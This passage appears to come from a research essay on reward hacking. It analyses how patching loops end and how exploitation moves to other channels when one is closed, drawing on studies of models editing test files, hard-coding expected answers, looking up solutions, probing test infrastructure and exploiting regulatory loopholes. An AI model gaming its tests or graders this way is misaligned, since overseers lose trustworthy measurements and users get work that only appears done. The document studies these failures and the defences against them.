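A poor judge therefore shortens the loop, which stops at the first exploit the judge accepts. Suppose the designers must patch 50 exploits to close off reward exploitation, and the judge recognises each one independently with the same probability. A judge that is right 90 percent of the time has about a 0.5 percent chance of recognising all 50. At 99 percent accuracy, the chance is about 61 percent. For a 90 percent chance, the judge must recognise 99.8 percent of exploits.

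Some automated judges are far below that level. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* reports that a trained model, when asked to review the loopholes it had found, flagged only 37 percent as exploitative. A loop that relied on that judgment would usually stop at the first or second exploit and would look successful from the outside.

### Rare failures

Some exploits appear only in unusual situations, and these are hard to find. Nayebi (2025), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, models alignment as a conversation in which people and AI systems exchange messages until they are likely to agree closely about every objective. The paper proves lower bounds on the effort this takes in the worst case, whatever method is used. Even for ideal reasoners, the amount of communication needed grows in proportion to the number of objectives. For reasoners with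 limited computing power, who learn about the task by sampling it, the effort can grow exponentially with the number of states if they also have to agree about rare events.

In *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, a summary of this and a related paper, Nayebi concludes that reward hacking is inevitable when the number of states is large. The bounds don't support a claim that strong about patching, because they describe the worst case and concern agreement across all the states, which closure doesn't require. Nayebi's practical advice, which is easier to apply, is that designers should stop trying to cover every state and focus their tests on the situations where a failure would do the most harm.

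An unfinished loop can also look finished because the remaining exploits are rare. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing an exploit that occurs in 1 run out of N, designers need about 3N runs. If the most common exploit occurs in 1 run out of 100, and each of the others is half as common as the one before, designers need about 300 runs to have that chance of seeing the first exploit and twice as many for each one after it.

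| Exploit | How often it occurs | Runs needed to find it |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 10th | 1 in 51,200 | About 150,000 |
| 20th | 1 in 52 million | About 160 million |

A team that tests 10,000 runs after each patch would probably find the first few exploits and then see nothing new. But once a rare, high-reward exploit occurs during training, further training can make it common, so a long period without new exploits doesn't prove that the loop is over.

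### Patches that remove too much and tools that add more

Broader patches end the loop sooner. In the 20-dimensional cube, patches that remove everything within 0.5 instead of 0.1 reduce the maximum number of patches from 10²⁰ to 2²⁰, or about a million. However, a single patch of that size at the centre of the cube removes every policy, so the loop ends with none left to use.

A less extreme patch might remove only the best honest policy, as the badly designed ban on C did in the five-policy example. The loop may then no longer stop at the acceptable policy with the highest proxy score. Designers can guard against this by checking each new patch against examples of good work before adopting it.

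New tools add policies after designers have started removing some. Giving the 10-state system a fifth action raises its number of deterministic policies from about 1 million to 9.8 million. Adding one dimension to the cube multiplies the maximum number of patches by 10. The loop would end for any fixed set of tools, but it may never end if developers keep adding tools before it finishes.

Old patches still help if they cover the new policies, as a general rule against changing the test files would.

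### A small world where the loop can finish

Osei's cleaning grid, from October 2026, shows what makes a complete set of patches possible. The proof of its guarantee follows each piece of dirt to the end of the episode, and so covers both of the robot's exploits.

| What happens to the dirt | Proxy gain | True score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot delivers it to the bin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The robot covers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
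| The robot picks it up and keeps it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot leaves it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the proxy gain equals the true score plus the cost, so the same holds for the totals. A hard cap on the cost therefore limits how far the true score can fall below the proxy gain. There are four pieces of dirt, so a robot with the maximum gain of 4 and a cap of 1 must have delivered at least three. With a cap of 0, the proxy gain and the true score are the same, and the loop has nothing left to patch. A cap doesn't guarantee a good result, though, because a robot that does nothing has a gain, true score and cost of 0, which satisfies any cap.

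With a fixed penalty instead of a cap, the trained robot stopped covering dirt but finished with a proxy gain of 3, a true score of 2 and a cost of 1. The cost came from the second exploit, keeping dirt, although Osei describes the policy as free of both. (The figures for the unpatched robot don't quite add up. Osei reports a gain of 2, but a reading that rises from 20 to 23 is a gain of 3.)

The training settings may explain why the second exploit survived. Picking up dirt earned 1 point immediately, while the 2-point penalty for keeping it came only at the end of the 40-step episode. Training weighted each step 5 percent less than the one before, so a penalty 14 steps away counted for only 2 × 0.95¹⁴, or about 0.98 points, less than the robot gained by picking up the dirt. To outweigh a pickup on the first step, the penalty would have had to be about 7.4 points. This explanation is an inference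 from the published settings. Osei attributes the unfinished cleaning to the robot moving back and forth near the edges of the grid.

So even with two known exploits and a cost that measured both, the designers would have needed another round of patching. With a hard cap they wouldn't have to choose a penalty, but the cap would be awkward to enforce because the cost of keeping dirt appears only at the last step, when it is too late to prevent. The designers would need a shield that blocks late pickups.

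Osei used a single arrangement of dirt and warns that the accounting may not hold in other environments. If the robot could also block the sensor's view, for example, the proxy gain would exceed the true score plus the cost until someone added the new exploit to the cost.

### One hundred rounds of new loopholes

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, from June 2026, tested the loop in a much richer setting. Its test bed, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated rule systems. The researchers based 32 of them on real regulations and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. Another 20 contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 have the same loopholes but are set in invented worlds.

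In each round, a language model reads the rules, the scoring system and all the patches so far, then writes six plans. A second model, the simulator, predicts each plan's outcome and scores it. Plans that break a patch earn nothing, and plans that beat the best score so far earn extra. The system turns each successful exploit into a new written rule, and training continues.

After ten rounds, the model had rediscovered 61.25 percent of the historical loopholes on average. In the airline system, which rewards a traveller for arriving as cheaply as possible, one plan touched on nine of the ten loopholes that the real amendments had closed. The plan was to buy a ticket for a longer route that connects in the city the traveller wants to reach, skip the last flight, and take only hand luggage so that no bag travels on without them.

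The model could find most of these loopholes before any training. An untrained copy found 53.75 percent of them when it wrote all 60 plans at once without seeing any patches. It may have read about some of them, since the real cases are public. But memory can't be the whole explanation, because the untrained copy also found 60.60 percent of the planted loopholes in the invented worlds, where the trained model found 52.10 percent.

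The researchers also multiplied the penalties in the scoring system by various amounts between 0 and 20. Larger penalties delayed the first loophole but had little effect on how many the model eventually found, because the penalties applied to bad outcomes, such as having an account suspended, and not to the loopholes themselves. A plan that uses a loophole but avoids those outcomes loses nothing when the penalty increases.

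For five of the historical systems, the researchers extended training to 100 rounds.

| Rule system | Loopholes found | Patches at the end | Round with the best score (counting from 0) | Plans that passed in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
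| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

New loopholes kept appearing because, according to the researchers, many patches targeted the visible form of an exploit rather than the mechanism behind it. The model could keep the mechanism and adapt its plan to the new wording, so each patch removed only a small region of the cube.

The last column is hard to interpret because so few plans passed. Each round had six plans, so 17 percent is a single plan, and in the other four systems none passed. The patches may have become so broad that they blocked almost everything, or the model may have kept proposing things that the rules already banned. To find out which, the researchers would have to check honest plans against the final list of patches. Those scores would also show whether the run had reached closure.

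The experiment's design favoured a long loop. The scoring system stayed the same throughout, so the patches could forbid exploits but not fix the reward that made them attractive. The bonus for beating the best score so far also pushed the model to look for something new. Finally, a language model wrote the patches, and an experienced regulator might have written broader ones.

Some loopholes might also come from the simulator's mistakes instead of the rules. Human reviewers accepted 89.8 percent of the simulator's interpretations of what a plan involved. The trained model couldn't reliably predict which of two plans the simulator would score higher, which suggests that the model was mostly exploiting the rules.

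Human lawmakers have also been slow to close loopholes. The American law underlying the drug-patent system let patent holders delay cheaper competitors with repeated lawsuits, which Congress restricted in 2003. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that another tactic, paying competitors to stay out of the market, could be challenged under competition law. Bills against other tactics were still awaiting approval in 2026.

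### Closing loopholes by hand

People have more success when they can change the scoring as well as the rules. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score well. The user supplies the scoring code, and AlphaEvolve can't edit it.

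Mathematicians often have an exact goal in mind, but the code that checks for it can still have gaps. AlphaEvolve found ways to exploit such gaps, and one user reported that it had created a new kind of list and redefined what the list's length meant. One mathematician said that "it takes a lot of effort to close the loopholes".

The mathematicians typically ran a short experiment, looked at what it produced, corrected the set-up and started again. They let an experiment run for days only when it seemed to be searching for the right thing. Over three months they ran more than 2,300 experiments, though many of the changes between them were unrelated to exploits.

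Some changes made the search easier but risked creating new exploits. One user wanted to slice every edge of a shape with as few planes as possible. The search had made little progress because near misses earned no credit, so the AlphaEvolve team suggested accepting solutions that missed some edges, with a high penalty for each miss. The user had pointed out that slicing 99 percent of the edges is a very different problem from slicing all of them. If the penalty were too low, the system could score well by solving the easier problem.

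Bäuerle and colleagues also provided an automated critic that checked each experiment for known kinds of exploit before it ran. The critic caught many common exploits, but new ones still often appeared during the search.

Even so, the mathematicians found new results and published several papers, so for at least some problems the loop ended well enough to be useful. Their conditions were favourable, since they were experts who could recognise a meaningless result, their answers were relatively easy to check, and they faced no strict limits on computing costs. The evidence comes mainly from interviews and messages, and Bäuerle and colleagues don't report how many repairs a typical problem needed. Each new problem needed new scoring code, which could have its own loopholes.

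## Where exploitation goes when one channel is closed

A patch can work as intended and still achieve little, because the system may exploit the remaining channels more. How often this happens affects how long the patching loop runs and how much each patch helps.

### Measuring displacement

The displacement ratio is the rise in exploitation through other channels divided by the fall in exploitation through the closed one. Suppose a coding model looks up answers on 40 tasks out of 100 and tampers with tests on 10. The designers cut off its network access, which ends the lookups, and tampering rises to 18 tasks. The ratio is 8/40, or 20 percent. At 100 percent, the patch moves exploitation to other channels without reducing the total. A negative ratio means exploitation through the other channels fell too.

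Total exploitation in this example falls from 50 tasks to 18, although tampering's share of it rises from 20 to 100 percent. That share would have reached 100 percent even if tampering had dropped to a single task.

Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, had eight models work on nine programming problems with faulty tests, some of which rejected valid answers. A model could exploit the tests by writing expected answers into its program (hard-coding) or by editing the test files. Gomez gave the models a tool for reporting faulty tests, a written policy against both exploits, or both. Each row of the table covers 360 runs.

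| Intervention | Runs with hard-coding | Runs with edited tests | Editing's share of exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 35 | 41% |
| Reporting tool | 32 | 22 | 41% |
| Policy | 12 | 23 | 66% |
| Tool and policy | 4 | 15 | 79% |

With both the tool and the policy, edits fell from 35 to 15, so the models did not switch from hard-coding to editing, although the last column alone could give that impression. If we treat hard-coding as the closed channel, the displacement ratio is −20/46, or about −43 percent. Two Gemini models made 27 of the 35 edits without any intervention and all 15 with both. The other six models, which had mostly hard-coded answers, stopped exploiting the tests when both were in place.

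The ratio is unreliable when the counts are small. With the policy alone, Gemini 3.5 Flash hard-coded answers in 5 runs instead of 6 and edited tests in 9 instead of 5, which gives a ratio of 400 percent.

Shares can also be misleading during training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows mathematically that a grader can accept more answers while a larger share of them are exploits. Suppose the grader accepts 50 percent of answers at first and 80 percent later, while the exploits' share of accepted answers rises from 10 to 25 percent. Correct answers still rise from 45 to 60 percent of all answers. If the exploits' share had risen to 50 percent, correct answers would have fallen to 40 percent.

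The ratio also depends on how designers define a channel. In the SocioHack experiment, *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* found that later exploits often complied with the wording of a patch but kept the old mechanism. Displacement was high if each version of the exploit counts as a separate channel, but if the mechanism is the channel, the patch never closed it.

### Repairing flaws while training continues

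Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, studied displacement during training. They trained an open coding model with 14 billion parameters on competition programming problems. The proxy reward was the fraction of tests passed in an incomplete test suite with one flaw each in how it compared answers, handled the end of a program and loaded its settings. A complete test suite, not used in training, measured the true objective. They counted an attempt as an exploit if it scored at least 0.8 on the flawed suite and below 0.1 on the complete one.

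The model improved on both suites at first. Its pass rate on the complete suite peaked at 49 percent around step 100 and later fell to 12 percent, while its pass rate on the flawed suite climbed to 86 percent. Exploits eventually levelled off at about 65 percent of attempts.

Around step 180, when exploits made up about 40 percent of attempts, Beigi and colleagues copied the model and continued training the copies under different rewards, without telling the copies what had changed. For three of the copies, they fixed two flaws and left one open. The table shows the results 60 steps later.

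| Flaw left open | Attempts that exploited it | Implied total for all exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers | 61% | 67–72% |
| Loading settings | 54% | 59–64% |
| Ending a program | 49% | 54–58% |

The open flaw accounted for 85 to 91 percent of the exploits in each copy. The totals in the last column are close to the 65 percent that the model reached with no repairs, so repairing two of the three flaws did little to reduce exploitation.

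The written results don't show how the exploits were divided among the three flaws when none had been repaired, so the displacement ratio can only be estimated roughly. If each flaw accounted for a third of the 65 percent, closing two of them would remove exploits in about 43 percent of attempts, and exploitation through other channels would rise from 22 percent to between 54 and 72 percent. The ratio would then be about 74 to 116 percent.

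Another copy trained on the complete test suite, which gave it a correct reward. Its exploitation rate fell from 40 to 6 percent within 20 steps, and then to 3 percent. After 80 steps, Beigi and colleagues switched this copy back to the flawed suite. It reached a sustained exploitation rate of 25 percent in 22 steps, compared with 164 when the model was first trained.

### A skill that outlasts the behaviour

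Beigi and colleagues argue that the model had learned a skill that remained after the behaviour stopped. To measure this skill, they showed the model a fixed set of programs that passed the flawed tests but failed the complete ones. For each program, they asked the model whether it solved the problem, whether a limited test would accept it, and how it might pass without being correct. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The skill score is the share of programs for which all three answers earned at least 4.

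| Reward after the copies were made | Final skill score |
|---|---|
| Original flawed tests | 0.78 |
| Tests with all three flaws repaired | 0.73 |
| Correct reward | 0.71 |
| Random numbers | About 0.15 |

The score was about 0.74 when the copies were made, so the correct reward removed nearly all the exploitation and hardly changed the skill. The written results don't include an exploitation rate for the copy with all three flaws repaired, which would help show whether it found a fourth. In the copies with one open flaw, the model got better at explaining that flaw 12 to 17 steps before it began exploiting the flaw more often.

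A high score doesn't show that a model is inclined to exploit its reward. A good code reviewer needs the skill it measures, and a correct reward doesn't penalize that skill. In a comparison of smaller models, the one with the highest score, 0.82, exploited its reward less than the other models that had been trained to follow instructions. But the skill does seem to contribute to exploitation. When Beigi and colleagues suppressed the patterns of internal activity associated with it, the exploitation rate fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary coding problems fell only from 61 to 59 percent.

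The rebound may also have been quick because the copy trained on the correct reward was still exploiting on 3 percent of attempts. If a training algorithm sampled eight attempts at each problem, about 22 percent of problems would have at least one exploit, so the flawed reward would have plenty of exploits to reinforce from the start. If the model had started with an exploit rate of 1 in 10,000, fewer than 1 problem in 1,000 would have one.

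Beigi and colleagues ran the rebound test only on the copy trained with the correct reward. Running it on the copy trained on random rewards could help separate the two explanations, because that copy still produced exploit-like answers on 4 to 7 percent of attempts, but its skill score had fallen to about 0.15. If it also rebounded within about 22 steps of returning to the flawed tests, the leftover exploits would be enough to explain the fast rebound. A much slower rebound would suggest that the skill matters.

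### Telling finished models not to cheat

Kouremetis and colleagues tried a much weaker intervention by telling finished models not to cheat. They tested 22 models from seven developers on 23 security challenges in which an agent has to find a hidden string of characters, as in AISI's tests. The agents could cheat by looking up published solutions on the web or by probing the test infrastructure, for instance by searching their own machine for the answer.

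Each model attempted every challenge under three prompts. The first did not mention cheating. The second was stricter and told the model to solve the challenge legitimately, without searching for the solution or reading the answer from the infrastructure. The third and strictest listed prohibited actions and warned that the evaluation was monitored and that any violation meant automatic failure. A language model and a pattern-matching program checked every run for cheating, and a person resolved the remaining disagreements.

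| Prompt | Tasks with attempted cheating | Cases of answer lookup | Cases of infrastructure probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 33.0% | 161 | 15 |
| Milder | 18.6% | 76 | 29 |
| Strictest | 8.5% | 25 | 20 |

Between the first and last rows, lookup fell by 136 cases and probing rose by 5, so the displacement ratio is 5/136, or about 4 percent. Some tasks involved both kinds of cheating. Tasks where a model probed without looking anything up rose from 6 to 18, which gives a ratio of about 9 percent. Either way, most of the lookups did not turn into probing.

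Honest failures replaced most of the cheating that the strictest prompt prevented. Under that prompt, the models cheated on 124 fewer tasks than with no instruction, solved 42 more honestly, and failed 82 more without cheating.

Displacement could still matter if probing does more harm than looking up an answer. By the simple count, though, each case of probing would have to be more than 27 times as harmful as a lookup to cancel out the fall in lookups.

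The milder prompt had a higher ratio. The table gives 14/85, or 16 percent, but the researchers excluded one model's run with that prompt because the model barely attempted the tasks. Excluding that model from the first row as well raises the ratio to between 19 and 26 percent. Much of the increase came from two Google models, whose probing rose from 2 cases to 12. One of them had unusually long sessions.

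The 4 percent figure supports only weak conclusions. Both anti-cheating prompts forbade probing as well as lookup, so the experiment doesn't show what models would do if designers prohibited only one. Each model also attempted each task only once per prompt, and chance alone could easily produce a rise from 15 cases to 20. Seven models that never probed without instructions did so under the strictest prompt. The prompt may have redirected them, or they may have had a slight tendency to probe that didn't show up in a single set of runs.

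### Why the two results differ

Displacement was strong when training continued under a flawed reward and small when finished models received instructions, possibly because training itself causes displacement. In the experiment by Beigi and colleagues, the flawed tests rewarded every successful exploit, which made similar exploits more common. The finished models in the security challenges and in Gray Swan's tests couldn't learn from one task to the next.

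A simulated control task supports this explanation. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) trained players to score against the computer-controlled goalkeeper in an ice-hockey video game. They defined a strategy as a type of shot from a particular area and counted it as successful if it scored at least 10 percent of the time. Across 20 separate runs, ordinary training kept finding the same two strategies. The researchers then stopped rewarding each strategy once a player had found it and trained a new player from scratch.

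All of the first ten rounds produced a new successful strategy. Later rounds failed more often, and only 3 of the last 11 succeeded. Because each player started from scratch, training could find another route to the reward without any skill left over from earlier exploits. The supply of good strategies was running low after 30 rounds, although another run of the experiment found some that this one had missed. (Not every strategy was an exploit, since some were ordinary ways to score.)

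The hockey experiment also shows how a ban can miss part of what it is meant to cover. One player shot from two places, depending on where it started. The ban covered a circle around its average position, which left out about a third of its shots. Another player scored without shooting, and the original system for recording strategies could not record this.

The two studies differ in more than training. Beigi and colleagues repaired the flaws, so the old exploits stopped working, whereas the security prompts forbade both channels but left them usable. Repairs to tests for finished models help separate these factors, and Thaman tried four of them, first separately and then all together.

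| Repair | Runs with exploits |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Restrict access to files | 4.1% |
| Randomise intermediate outputs | 5.2% |
| Protect the grader | 3.8% |
| Verify each step | 4.4% |
| All four | 0.8% |

Each repair alone reduced the exploit rate from 6.5 percent, so displacement was not complete. The four reductions add up to 8.5 percentage points, more than the original rate, so the repairs must have overlapped. Some displacement is still possible. All four repairs together left a rate of 0.8 percent, lower than the 1.3 percent we would expect if each had removed the same fraction of exploits whether or not the others were in place. The difference might mean that models sometimes switched channels when only one was closed, but we can't calculate a displacement ratio without separate rates for each channel.

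These results suggest that repairs don't cause strong displacement unless training continues. Displacement may also depend on whether honest work can succeed. Thaman's models completed about 83 percent of tasks both with and without the repairs, so they usually had a good alternative to cheating. When Thaman made the honest work harder and left the same shortcuts available, exploitation rose in all 13 models. In OpenAI's o3, it rose from 11.8 to 19.6 percent. The model that Beigi and colleagues trained passed the complete tests on only about half of its attempts at best, so a working exploit was more attractive.

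Even when honest success is impossible, closing one channel can reduce cheating. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests for coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. Making the tests read-only was particularly effective for Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing them. This means the model didn't always switch to another method when it could no longer edit the tests.

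OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including some that read-only files don't prevent, such as recognising a particular test and returning the expected answer. The same fix can therefore leave very different amounts of cheating in two models even if neither changes its methods, which is a reason for caution when comparing one 14-billion-parameter model with the average of 22 others.

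Models may also cheat less if they have an acceptable way to stop. Zhong and colleagues let models abandon a task and ask for human help, which reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent. This option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. In Gomez's experiment, models almost never both reported a faulty test and exploited it in the same run.

Differences in measurement could also explain some of the gap. Beigi and colleagues counted only successful exploits, while Kouremetis and colleagues also counted failed attempts. Only Kouremetis and colleagues would therefore have counted a model that tried a closed channel and failed.

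A more direct comparison would use one model and one set of flaws. Researchers could vary whether they repaired a flaw or only forbade its use, and whether training continued afterwards. They could then count attempts and successes separately for each channel to see which difference mattered most.

### When to measure

Displacement can take time to appear. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes models that could earn reward either by solving programming problems or by rewriting the tests. At first they rewrote the tests with checks that their own solutions failed. They then tried to solve the problems honestly, but earned little reward from that either. Finally, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time so that any solution would pass, and this exploit dominated the rest of training. A researcher who measured exploitation during the honest phase would have concluded that the problem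 had gone away.

*Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) notes that repairs completed before training miss leaks that appear only after tens of training updates. It proposes repairing environments during training and accepting a patch only if it leaves the task's specification intact, stops the known exploit and still lets a good solution pass. These checks can show that a repair works, but designers can detect displacement only if they also keep counting exploits in unrepaired channels.
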